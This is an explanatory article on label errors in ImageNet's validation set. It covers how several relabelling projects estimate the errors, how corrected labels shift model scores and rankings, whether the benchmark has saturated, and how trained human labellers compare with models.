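At first, annotators were supposed to label every visible object. This led to boxes around objects a few dozen pixels wide, which people could recognise only by zooming in and guessing from the context. The labels therefore depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the researchers limited the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing. Other questions, such as whether a toy gun is a gun, led them to add tags for toys and drawings, for reflections, and for objects that people can identify only by reading text in the picture.

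Finally, the annotators began a second pass with the finished rules and with suggestions from multimodal language models, which take images as input and answer in text. An earlier trial had looked at difficult photographs where one such model, GPT-4o, disagreed with the annotators. In about half of them, the annotators accepted its answer or added it to their own. The second pass was still under way when Volkov and colleagues published their results, but they expected only minor changes. The counts at that point were:

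| | One valid class | Several valid classes | No valid class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original label right | 28,685 | 15,279 | 0 | 43,964 |
| Original label wrong | 2,763 | 1,387 | 1,886 | 6,036 |
| Total | 31,448 | 16,666 | 1,886 | 50,000 |

The 12% consists of 4,150 photographs that show a different class (8.3%) and 1,886 that show none of the classes (3.8%). Only 57% of the validation photographs meet the assumption behind top-1 accuracy, that the original label is the only valid class.

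A third of the photographs (33.3%) have more than one valid class, compared with 15% to 22% in the earlier projects that used lists of suggestions. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their original rule of labelling everything. In 912 of these 16,666 photographs, all the labels belong to a single box because only one object is labelled. For example, the software automatically added "mushroom" to every agaric, and a woollen cardigan counts as both "cardigan" and "wool".

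ReImageNet has biases too. Defining classes by their photographs probably lowers the error rate, because a label that is wrong by the dictionary can be right under the new definition. A mistaken definition affects every photograph in the class. The annotators were all European and had to look up some objects, such as the abaya, online. They also relied on online sources to identify species, so they may have missed errors that a specialist would catch. The models' suggestions may also have influenced them.

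### Why the estimates differ

The table below counts an original label as wrong if the project's reviewers did not accept it, including when they accepted no class. It applies this rule to all the projects as far as possible. For the three projects that used lists of suggestions, the figures come from Volkov and colleagues' counts.

| Project | Validation photographs covered | Who judged | Original label wrong | Several valid classes |
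|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | Experts | 4.5% | 18.3% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 50,000, of which people checked 5,440 | Crowd workers | 4.6% | Not comparable |
| Volkov and colleagues (ReImageNet) | 50,000 | Trained annotators | 12.1% | 33.3% |
| Luccioni and Rolnick | 13,450, wild animals only | Wildlife experts | 12.3% | Not measured |
| Beyer and colleagues (ReaL) | 50,000, of which people checked 24,889 | Crowd workers | 15.4% | 14.9% |
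| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | Crowd workers | 18.0% | 21.6% |

Using the same definition of an error barely narrows the range, so differences in definition explain only a small part of it. Photographs without an accepted class explain more. Leaving them out lowers the error rate to 9.7% for ReaL and 8.6% for ReImageNet, which brings the two much closer. Northcutt and colleagues' figure is so low because of coverage. Tsipras and colleagues' figure is probably high largely because untrained workers had to choose between similar classes.

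Kisel and colleagues give another figure of about 20%, which they attribute to Northcutt and colleagues' data when only unanimous decisions are counted. This figure can't be a direct count of errors in the whole validation set, because the workers checked only 10.9% of the photographs.

Similar error rates can also hide disagreement about which labels are wrong. Kisel and colleagues found that 57% of the validation images had reviews from more than one earlier project, but that all the projects gave identical labels for only 33% of the validation set. Requiring identical labels is a strict test of agreement, since two projects can both accept the original label and still differ about a second object.

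Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, asked only whether ReaL and ReImageNet agree that the original label is right. The comparison covers 48,912 photographs and leaves out those where ReImageNet's annotators were unsure:

| | Right according to ReImageNet | Wrong according to ReImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Right according to ReaL | 39,054 | 2,402 |
| Wrong according to ReaL | 4,448 | 3,008 |

ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the label is right for 86% of the photographs. Because most labels are right, two projects that rejected labels at random at the same rates would still agree on 77%. ReImageNet's annotators accepted 60% of the labels that ReaL rejects. Both projects reject the same 6% of labels, and at least one of them rejects 20%, a range that covers all the published estimates.

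Guo traces most of ReaL's extra rejections to photographs for which ReaL's workers accepted none of the suggested classes. ReImageNet is probably more reliable on these photographs, because its annotators could label any object they noticed. The 2,402 labels that only ReImageNet rejects may include errors that ReaL's six models shared, but experts have not yet checked the photographs on which the two projects disagree.

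## What happens to scores and rankings when the labels are corrected?

Corrected labels raise almost every model's score, but by different amounts. On ReImageNet, zero-shot models and multimodal language models gain between two and six percentage points, while the strongest model trained on ImageNet's own labels gains almost nothing. The best and worst models keep their ranks, but several in the middle change order.

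### Scoring against several correct answers

On corrected labels, a prediction counts as right if it is any one of the classes that reviewers accepted for the photograph. Beyer and colleagues introduced this measure for their ReaL labels, and later teams adapted it. Write *p<sub>i</sub>* for a model's highest-ranked class on photograph *i*, *L<sub>i</sub>* for the set of accepted classes, and *V* for the photographs that have at least one. Volkov and colleagues compute

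$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\mathbf{1}\left[p_i\in L_i^{*}\right]$$

where *L<sub>i</sub>*\* is *L<sub>i</sub>* plus any class that means the same as one already in it, such as "notebook computer" for "laptop".

Tsipras and colleagues found that when only the original label counts as correct, models score more than ten points lower on photographs with several objects than on other photographs. The gap almost disappeared when they accepted the label of any object in the picture.

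Researchers differ in how they score photographs with no valid class. Volkov and colleagues leave out all 1,886 of them, so their scores cover 48,114 photographs. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had earlier relabelled 625 of the classes and counted every answer on such photographs as correct. Each model was therefore marked correct on 1,345 of the 31,250 photographs, whatever it answered. This rule raises the scores of weak models most, because they make more mistakes on the other photographs. It adds about 0.4 points to the score of EVA-02, the best model in the comparison, and 2.3 points to that of PaliGemma 2, the worst. The two papers come from the same group and test some of the same models, but their scores are not comparable.

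### Scores on the ReaL labels

The first large comparison was in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, where Beyer and colleagues scored about 30 models on both sets of labels. Among the less accurate half, each extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 extra points on ReaL. Among the more accurate half, it went with only 0.51. These are some of the scores:

| | Original labels | ReaL labels |
|---|---|---|
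| VGG-16 | 71.56% | 79.01% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10% | 82.94% |
| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.54% |
| Noisy Student | 88.38% | 90.55% |
| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.02% |

Noisy Student, the best single model at the time, led BiT-L by 0.83 points on the original labels but by 0.01 on ReaL. The last row shows how the original labels score on ReaL when treated as a model's predictions. A model that matched them all would score lower on ReaL than BiT-L did in 2020, because ReaL's reviewers rejected some of those labels.

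Part of the fall from 0.86 to 0.51 occurs because a model with few errors left has less room to improve. Between ResNet-50 and Noisy Student, errors fell by 51% on the original labels and by 45% on ReaL. By this measure, most of the progress was real, though somewhat smaller than the original scores suggested.

### How many wrong labels would reverse a ranking?

Northcutt and colleagues tested whether wrong labels could lead someone to choose the wrong model. They corrected the labels of 1,428 validation photographs for which their workers had agreed on a single new label, and removed the photographs for which the workers had not agreed. The ranking of 34 trained models from PyTorch and Keras was essentially unchanged on this corrected set.

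The ranking did change when they looked at the 1,428 corrected photographs alone. These are some of their scores there, with each model's rank in brackets:

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-Large (Keras) | 19.6% (1) | 66.3% (29) |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% (9) | 66.8% (28) |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% (20) | 73.7% (2) |
| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 11.1% (31) | 59.0% (34) |
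| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 6.5% (34) | 82.4% (1) |

ResNet-18 is a smaller network than NASNet-Large. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that larger networks are better at reproducing systematic label errors and therefore do worse on these photographs once the labels are corrected.

They then estimated how common such photographs would have to be for the smaller network to win overall. If a share *N* of the test consists of corrected photographs, a model's expected accuracy is

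$$A(N)=N\,A_C+(1-N)\,A_B$$

where *A<sub>C</sub>* is its accuracy on the corrected photographs and *A<sub>B</sub>* its accuracy on the others. In the actual validation set, *N* was 2.9% by their count. They simulated higher values by dropping correctly labelled photographs at random, and reported that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 at 9%.

That figure probably refers to the Keras version of ResNet-50. PyTorch's ResNet-50 is about 6.4 points more accurate than its ResNet-18 on the full validation set and 8.7 points less accurate on the corrected photographs. The two models' accuracy lines therefore cross at roughly 6.4 / (6.4 + 8.7), or 42%, which is close to another crossing on the researchers' graph, at 43%. So the amount of label noise needed to reverse this ranking depends heavily on which version of ResNet-50 is used.

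The corrected scores also favour models that resemble a ResNet-50, because a ResNet-50 flagged the photographs and proposed their new labels. A difference in size can't explain why the 12 models with the highest corrected scores all come from PyTorch. Size also seems to matter, though, since corrected scores among PyTorch's ResNets fall from 82.4% with 18 layers to 70.5% with 152. But the negative relation between original and corrected scores disappeared when Northcutt and colleagues used top-5 accuracy.

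The experiment shows that models can rank very differently on a selected group of mislabelled photographs, and that a different model could score highest on a test with many more of them. It does not show that ImageNet's published rankings are wrong, or identify what caused the difference. Northcutt and colleagues say that the larger networks may have fitted errors in the training labels, that their designers may have tuned them to errors in the validation labels, or that they may be more sensitive when training and test labels follow different rules.

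By ReImageNet's count, wrong labels with a valid replacement are about three times as common as Northcutt and colleagues assumed. They affect 4,150 of the 48,114 photographs with a valid class, or 8.6%. That is close to the 9% at which the two networks were supposed to switch places, but most of these photographs were not selected in the same way, so the formula can't predict which network would score higher on them, and the models have to be scored again.

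### Scores on ReImageNet

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the same 48,114 photographs with both sets of labels:

| Model | How it classifies | Original labels | ReImageNet | Gain | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 | 1 → 1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 89.82% | 90.52% | 0.70 | 2 → 2 |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | 1.16 | 3 → 5 |
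| SigLIP 2, giant | Zero-shot | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 | 4 → 3 |
| DINOv3 | Nearest neighbours | 86.49% | 87.69% | 1.20 | 5 → 7 |
| SigLIP 2, smaller | Zero-shot | 85.82% | 88.43% | 2.61 | 6 → 4 |
| SigLIP | Zero-shot | 84.87% | 87.86% | 2.99 | 7 → 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Answers in words | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 | 8 → 8 |
| Qwen3-VL | Answers in words | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 | 9 → 9 |
| Gemma 4 | Answers in words | 69.48% | 74.87% | 5.39 | 10 → 10 |

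The last three are multimodal language models, from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google, whose answers the researchers matched to the nearest class name.

GPT-5.4 gains more points than SigLIP because it starts with more errors, and the new labels turn about a fifth of each model's errors into correct answers. Starting accuracy doesn't explain why the giant SigLIP 2 gains almost twice as much as DINOv3, since the two start within 0.3 points of each other. DINOv3 learned without labels, but here it classifies a photograph by the labels of the 11 most similar training photographs, so errors in those labels affect its answers. Volkov and colleagues conclude that models gain more from the correction when they depend less on ImageNet's labels.

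The changes in rank are small and agree with those in the earlier relabelling of 625 classes, where Kisel and colleagues compared 13 models. Ranked by score, DINOv3 with nearest neighbours fell from fourth to seventh and EfficientNetV2-XL from third to fifth. The two versions of SigLIP 2 rose from fifth to third and from sixth to fourth, and SigLIP rose from seventh to sixth. The other eight models kept their places. The same group made both sets of labels by similar methods, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

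The order changes much more on the 1,894 photographs where Kisel and colleagues' annotators judged the label wrong and replaced it with a single class. InternVL3.5, an open multimodal language model that came 11th overall, was first on these with 39.0%, and EVA-02 was 12th with 26.8%. These scores are provisional because, when annotators looked at the same photographs again, they decided that 50.6% of their earlier corrections had been completely wrong. During this second look they could see anonymous suggestions from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, which may have swayed them towards those models' answers.

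How much a model gains also depends on who corrected the labels. Volkov and colleagues scored EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 against three older relabellings as well, leaving out the photographs for which each had no accepted class:

| Labels | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all 50,000 photographs | 90.7% | 71.3% | 19.4 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 96.3% | 78.2% | 18.1 |
| ReaL | 91.4% | 77.5% | 13.9 |
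| ReImageNet | 91.4% | 77.6% | 13.7 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 84.7% | 73.9% | 10.9 |

EVA-02's accuracy is nearly 12 points higher on one set of corrected labels than on another. The relabelling projects covered different photographs, but that explains little of the difference, because EVA-02 scores between 91.0% and 91.4% on each project's selection when scored with ReImageNet's labels. An "accuracy on corrected labels" is therefore hard to interpret unless the relabelling is named. All four relabellings bring the two models' scores closer together.

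### How often models repeat a wrong label

The label corrections changed many of EVA-02's answers from right to wrong or the reverse, according to a calculation from Volkov and colleagues' scores. The model's net gain was only 0.05 points, which amounts to 24 photographs.

When a photograph's original label is right, a model answer that matches it is also an accepted answer. On these photographs, a model therefore can't have more matches with the original label than accepted answers. If its total matches across all photographs exceed that number of accepted answers, the extra matches must come from photographs whose original label is wrong.

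| | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the original label, all 48,114 photographs | 43,943 | 34,902 |
| Accepted answers where the label is right and is the only valid class (28,685 photographs) | 27,799 | 23,212 |
| Accepted answers where the label is right and other classes are valid too (15,279 photographs) | 14,772 | 12,313 |
| First row minus the other two | 1,372 | −623 |

EVA-02 must have repeated the wrong label on at least 1,372 of the 4,150 mislabelled photographs (33%), though rounding in the published percentages could shift that count by about five. The true share is probably higher, because on some photographs with several valid classes EVA-02 will have named one other than the original label. It can't be above 66%, because EVA-02 gave an accepted answer on 1,396 of them. The score barely moved because the corrections turned those 1,396 answers from wrong to right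 and at least 1,372 others from right to wrong.

For GPT-5.4 the result is negative, so the calculation sets no lower limit on how many wrong labels it repeats, and it may still repeat many. The negative result does imply that on at least 623 correctly labelled photographs, GPT-5.4 named a different class that is also valid.

The scores for the 625 relabelled classes allow a direct count. Kisel and colleagues report how often each model is right by both sets of labels. Subtracting this from its original score leaves the photographs where it is right only by the original label, and these all have a label that the annotators rejected. There are 2,972 photographs with a rejected label and at least one valid class, and the models answered them roughly as follows:

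| Answer | EVA-02 | SigLIP 2, giant | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rejected original label | 1,800 (61%) | 1,416 (48%) | 1,128 (38%) |
| A class the annotators accepted | 840 (28%) | 1,025 (34%) | 1,131 (38%) |
| Some other class | 332 (11%) | 531 (18%) | 713 (24%) |

A model can repeat a rejected label without having learned it from ImageNet. Some wrong labels are natural mistakes, such as confusing two snakes that look almost the same, and some rejected labels may have been right. SigLIP 2 and GPT-4o can make the same mistakes without any training on ImageNet's labels. EVA-02 repeats these labels much more often than they do, and that gap is stronger evidence that it learned them from ImageNet than the repetition alone.

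This is probably because the training labels have many of the same faults, so a network scores higher on the validation labels when it repeats errors it learned in training. One example comes from four classes of the weasel family that an expert relabelled. Kisel and colleagues renamed "black-footed ferret" to "domestic ferret" to fit its photographs, then measured the share of that class each model recognised. EVA-02 fell from 74% with the original labels to 60% with the expert's, which moved some photographs into the class from others. The giant SigLIP 2 rose from 78% to 91%.

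A model can also learn which of several correct answers ImageNet usually uses as the label. Beyer and colleagues calculated the score a model would get by picking at random among each photograph's ReaL labels. For the class "desktop computer", most of whose photographs also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, that score is about 30%. Noisy Student reached 71%, and even the much older VGG-16 reached 60%. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, since a search for "desktop computer" probably returns pictures in which the whole computer is prominent. But prominence can't explain why models also do much better than random choice on photographs like those labelled "pickelhaube", where Tsipras and colleagues found that most people consider another object the main one.

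Beyer and colleagues also tried removing suspicious labels from the training set. They divided the training photographs into ten parts, trained BiT-L on nine and had it predict the labels of the tenth, and repeated this for each part. They discarded every photograph whose label disagreed with the prediction. They also changed the training objective so that a network could assign several classes to one photograph. A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way fell from 82.9% to 81.6% on ReaL when they extended training from 270 to 900 passes through the data. With both changes, it scored 84.3% after 270 passes and 84.1% after 900. This is what one would expect if long training makes a network memorise wrong labels. After 900 passes, the changes also raised the score on the original labels from 75.9% to 78.5%, so a network doesn't need to learn ImageNet's errors to improve its ImageNet score.

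### Does accepting several labels make the test easier?

The language models gain partly because the new test is more lenient. If a photograph shows a desk, a keyboard and a mouse, a model can now name any of the three. On the 2,972 photographs with a rejected label, GPT-4o gained 1,131 correct answers and lost 1,128, a net gain of three. Nearly all of its six-point gain on the 625 classes therefore comes from photographs with no valid class, where any answer counts as correct, and from photographs where it named a valid class other than the original label.

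EVA-02 gained 932 correct answers in these two ways and lost a net 960 on the photographs with a rejected label. The corrections reduced its lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7. About half of that reduction came from the more lenient scoring and half from EVA-02's losses on rejected labels.

Volkov and colleagues tested the objection by going back to one correct answer per picture. They expanded the box around each annotated object as far as it could go without touching another box, and left out boxes that already overlapped. The resulting 38,628 crops each contain exactly one annotated object and cover, on average, 82% of the original picture.

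| Model | Whole photographs, ReImageNet | One-object crops |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, giant | 89.0% | 78.9% |
| SigLIP 2, smaller | 88.5% | 78.0% |
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 77.8% |
| SigLIP | 88.0% | 77.3% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.5% | 77.3% |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | 88.3% | 76.7% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 74.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 65.8% |

Every model does worse on the crops, and EVA-02 loses its lead. Gemma 4 trails it by 12 points here, compared with 16 on whole photographs and 22 on the original labels. So the models that don't depend on ImageNet's labels narrow the gap even when each picture has a single right answer. But the crops have their own bias, because networks trained on whole ImageNet photographs may cope badly with the unusual framing. Volkov and colleagues give this as the likely reason for even larger losses on tighter crops. Because of the cost, they did not run GPT-5.4 or Qwen3-VL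 on the one-object crops, so Gemma 4 is the only language model in this test.

A smaller test uses 323 whole photographs, each with several valid classes. In each photograph, all the objects that annotators marked as immediately noticeable belong to one class, and only that class counts as correct. Gemma 4 scored 82.0%, GPT-5.4 79.6%, EVA-02 74.3% and Qwen3-VL 67.8%. With so few photographs, each score is uncertain by four or five points. The test also suits the language models, because they were told to name the dominant object.

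The expert identified the animal in 159 photographs from the weasel family and gave each a single label, which avoids both cropping and multiple answers. On these photographs, GPT-4o rose from 64.2% to 84.3% and the giant SigLIP 2 from 67.9% to 91.8%, while EVA-02 rose only from 73.6% to 80.5%. The pattern is therefore the same when only one answer counts as correct, although four classes are too few to represent ImageNet, and Kisel and colleagues chose these four because their labels were known to be bad.

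The leniency of the scoring rule can matter more than the label corrections. Guo compared two rules on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that an earlier model had failed to classify, using the half that comes from ImageNet's validation set. Accepting either the original label or any of ReImageNet's classes raised the accuracy of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found, and leaving out pictures with none, raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%, which could be due to chance. Under this stricter rule, 26% of the model's former errors became correct and 13% of its former correct answers became errors. The ranking of the models changed little, and none of the top ten moved by more than two places.

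## Has ImageNet accuracy reached its ceiling?

The record top-1 score has hardly moved since 2022. It rose from 90.2% in March 2020 to 91.0% in May 2022, and the highest well-documented score is now 91.1%, from February 2023. Despite this plateau, the best models still have errors to correct. People who reviewed the remaining mistakes found that most come from faulty labels or from classes that are hard to tell apart, but that some are plain errors.

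### The record since 2012

| Year | Model | Top-1 | Weights | Extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 56.5% | 61 million | None |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 7 million | None |
| 2015 | Inception-v3 | 77.3% | 27 million | None |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 | 85.4% | 829 million | About a billion Instagram photographs |
| 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | 480 million | JFT images, without their labels |
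| 2020 | Meta Pseudo Labels | 90.2% | 480 million | JFT images, without their labels |
| 2021 | CoAtNet-7 | 90.88% | 2.4 billion | JFT images |
| 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | 2.1 billion | JFT and captioned web images |
| 2023 | BASIC-L, trained with Lion | 91.1% | 2.4 billion | JFT and captioned web images |

JFT is a private image collection at Google. *MAPS* (2026) lists the first three scores, which are for checkpoints that PyTorch distributes. They indicate how accurate networks were in those years, but they were not records at the time. Most of the later scores come from OpenCodePapers, a public table of published results. It omits CoAtNet-7, so that score comes from Wizwand, a similar site.

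Every record since 2018 has relied on extra training images. Scores from models trained without them have levelled off too. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1k, and compares it with earlier bests of 85.4% for transformers and 85.5% for convolutional networks. But OpenCodePapers lists MOAT-3, a 2022 network also trained only on ImageNet-1k, at 86.7%.

Larger networks have not ended the plateau. A 2023 model with 6.5 billion parameters reached 90.1%, slightly below what Meta Pseudo Labels reached three years earlier with 480 million. EVA-02 passes 90% with 304 million, according to *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025).

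The 91.1% comes from Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. They had a computer search through small programs for a better optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training, and it found Lion. At each step, Lion combines the current gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the network's error, with a running average of earlier gradients. It uses only the sign of the result, so every weight moves by the same amount. BASIC-L scored 90.9% with an older optimiser and 91.1% with Lion. The paper gives the previous best as 91.0%, so the lead is about 50 photographs. Because both scores are rounded to one decimal place, the true lead could be anywhere from almost none to 100.

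No higher score has clearly replaced it. Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), a leaderboard updated in May 2026, omits the Lion result and still ranks CoCa first. The best 2024 entry on OpenCodePapers scores 89.5%.

Scores have risen more recently for models that don't fine-tune on ImageNet, which are closing the gap with the fine-tuned record but remain below it. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 76.2% in 2021, and BASIC-L with Lion reached 88.3% in 2023, two points above the previous best. In February 2026, *Xray-Visual Models* reported 89.3% with a linear probe, a new best for that method.

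### Three meanings of saturation

People who call ImageNet saturated may mean that scores have stopped rising, that most of the remaining mistakes are label errors, or that researchers have stopped trying to improve the score.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if its best models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest result anyone has observed. If the best models are indistinguishable for some other reason, such as a weakness they all share, the benchmark has stagnated. The researchers acknowledge that the two are often hard to tell apart because nobody knows the true ceiling.

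They studied 60 text benchmarks and mention ImageNet only as an example of near-ceiling scores, but their formula also works for ImageNet. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, then

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}},\qquad S=\exp(-R^2)$$

The denominator is the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of photographs. *S* is near 1 when the gap between the models is small compared with this uncertainty, and near 0 when the gap is large.

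The five best scores are 91.1%, 91.0%, 90.98%, 90.94% and 90.88%. Two of them are for "model soups", which average the weights of several fine-tuned copies of a network. By default, Akhtar and colleagues set *n*<sub>eff</sub> to the square root of the number of test items, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate their comparison. For ImageNet that is 224, which gives an *S* of 0.99, which they class as "very high". If *n*<sub>eff</sub> is instead set to 50,000, the full number of photographs, *S* is 0.23, or "low".

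The default setting is too lenient for a test of this size and would make the records of 2018 and 2020 indistinguishable, although they differ by 2,400 correctly classified photographs. But even with all 50,000 photographs, the gap of 0.22 points between the first and fifth models is within the 0.35 points that chance could explain. This calculation assumes that each model was tested on different photographs. Comparing the models' answers on the same photographs could detect smaller differences, so the top five may not be tied, but their scores alone are not enough to rank them.

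Researchers still use the benchmark, but many new papers aim for the highest accuracy at a given size or speed rather than the overall record. In *LiAuto-MindViT* (2026), for example, the main result is a family of small networks. One has 36.8 million weights, fewer than AlexNet, and scores 83.9%. The largest beats its closest rival by 0.4 points with 15.2 million fewer weights.

The plateau is hard to interpret because the record may have stopped rising partly because few teams now train a model with billions of weights just to gain a tenth of a point. Finding out how much room for improvement is left requires looking at the remaining errors.

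### Why wrong labels do not set a fixed ceiling

If 12% of the labels are wrong, it seems that no model should score above 88%. The record is three points higher because a model can match a wrong label. Let *e* be the share of wrong labels, *a* the model's accuracy on correctly labelled photographs, and *m* the share of wrong labels that it matches. Then

$$\text{top-1 accuracy}=(1-e)\,a+e\,m$$

ReImageNet puts *e* at 12.1%, so a model that matched every correct label and no wrong ones would score 87.9%. To reach 91.1%, a model would have to match at least 26% of the wrong labels, and more if it missed any correct ones.

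Photographs with several valid classes also affect the limit. Suppose a program recognised every object perfectly but didn't know which one ImageNet's label referred to. It would match the label on the 28,685 photographs where the label is right and is the only valid class. On the 15,279 where the label is right but other classes are valid too, choosing a valid class at random would match the label at most half the time, so the program would score no more than 73%. It could do better by naming the most prominent object, since the label often refers to that. But to score above 87.9%, the share of photographs whose label is right, it would also need to know how ImageNet's labels go wrong.

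The only strict limit comes from the 29 pairs of identical validation photographs with different labels. A model that always gives identical photographs the same answer must get at least one in each pair wrong, so it can't score above 99.94%. The practical limit is lower and depends on how predictable the labels are, including the wrong ones. A model can easily learn to reproduce a labeling error that occurs throughout the training set, but not one caused by a worker's stray click. The record could therefore still rise, but part of any increase might come from better prediction of label errors.

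### How accurate are people?

The often-quoted human error rate of 5.1% comes from one annotator and uses the top-5 measure. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) reports a more careful comparison, in which five people each gave one answer per photograph. An answer counted as correct if it named any class that expert reviewers had accepted for that photograph.

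The five labellers, A to E, were members of the research team. A, B and C had helped write the answer key by reviewing 182,597 distinct model predictions on about 40,000 photographs. They then stayed away from the data for six months to reduce the chance of remembering the answers. D and E had never seen the test photographs.

The labellers began training in October 2019 on validation photographs that were not part of the test. They practised on groups that people find difficult, such as terriers, monkeys and insects, and got immediate feedback on each answer. They also wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar classes apart and consulted a dog show judge. During the test, they could look at this guide and at 100 training photographs of each class, compared with only 13 for the annotators in the earlier study.

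The test had 1,000 photographs from the validation set, one for each class, and 1,000 from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that imitates the original collection process. Labellers typically spent 26 seconds on a photograph, though a few took up to 40 minutes, and the whole task took about 36 hours. Afterwards they reviewed all the human answers, mixed with answers from models so that nobody could tell whose they were. These are the results on the validation photographs:

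| | All classes | Without dogs | Objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 82.5% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 94.1% | 92.3% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

FixRes, the best model in the test, has a top-1 accuracy of 86.4% on the original labels. Three of the five people beat it, including both who had not worked on the answer key. Labeller E's lead over FixRes is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.037).

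The differences between kinds of photograph are much larger. On the 590 classes of objects, all five people did better than every model. The people lost most of their points on animals, especially dogs. All five missed the same ten of the 2,000 photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models in the study missed the same 27 photographs, including 19 of objects such as a cup and a nail. On ImageNet-V2, people scored within about a point of their validation accuracy, while the three models above lost between five and eight points.

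The labellers had far more practice than most people would get, so their scores don't represent ordinary human performance. Shankar and colleagues expect that longer training would improve these scores, so the scores aren't an upper limit on human performance either.

Two years later, Vasudevan and colleagues compared labeller E with two newer models, ViT-3B and Greedy Soups, on the same 1,000 validation photographs, using an updated answer key. ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion weights, has a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%, and Greedy Soups, a model soup, has 90.9%.

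| | All classes | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

Both models now beat the best labeller overall, because they are better at recognising species and breeds. On objects, labeller E's lead over Greedy Soups is about one photograph. So by 2022, models had matched or passed a highly trained person on this task, though this comparison doesn't measure how many of their remaining errors a person would find obvious.

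### Reviewing the mistakes by hand

Vasudevan and colleagues examined all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B made on the 20,000 validation photographs in Shankar and colleagues' answer key. A panel of five reviewed them, discussed any disagreements and settled them by majority vote. The panel used the other validation photographs of a class to decide what it covered, and sometimes searched the web for evidence. In one case, the model had classified a yellow car with no taxi sign as a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found pictures of the same kind of car being used as a taxi there, and accepted the answer.

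"When Does Dough Become a Bagel? Analyzing the Remaining Mistakes on ImageNet" reviewed 676 answers from a model that had been marked wrong. It classed 298 of them (44%) as correct, or as impossible to judge because the photograph was too unclear or the label too faulty. It called a remaining mistake "major" if someone who understood the classes would find it obviously wrong, such as mistaking pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. Confusing two similar breeds of large white dog was "minor".

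| ViT-3B's answers | Photographs | Share of the 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't match the original label | About 2,100 | 10.5% |
| Not accepted by the 2020 answer key | 676 | 3.4% |
| Still wrong after the panel's review | 378 | 1.9% |
| Obviously wrong | About 155 | 0.8% |

The first row is an estimate from the model's score on the full validation set. By this count, fewer than one in five of the answers scored as wrong under top-1 accuracy are real mistakes, and about one in fourteen is an obvious mistake.

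The panel also sorted the 378 mistakes by type. In 64%, the model confused two similar classes. In another 14%, the object had no class of its own and the model chose a similar one, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla. In a further 14%, the model named something that wasn't there, often because the surroundings suggested it, such as "desktop computer" for a desk with only a screen and a mouse. In the other 8%, the object was an unusual example of its class.

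After the same kind of review, Greedy Soups had 249 mistakes, of which 36%, or about 89, were major errors, the kind people would notice most. ViT-3B had 155 major errors, although its top-1 accuracy is only 1.4 points lower.

These counts are probably too low. The panel reviewed only answers scored as wrong, so it could change errors to correct answers but not the reverse. If a model repeated a wrong label that the 2020 reviewers had accepted, nobody checked it. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that the panel used its own judgement to separate major errors from minor ones.

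ImageNet-Major is a small test built from the major mistakes. It contains the 68 photographs on which at least three of four models made a major mistake. The models were ViT-3B, Greedy Soups, a network pretrained on Instagram photographs, and a zero-shot version of CoCa. ViT-3B scores zero by design, while Greedy Soups got 19 right, the Instagram network 9, and CoCa 24.

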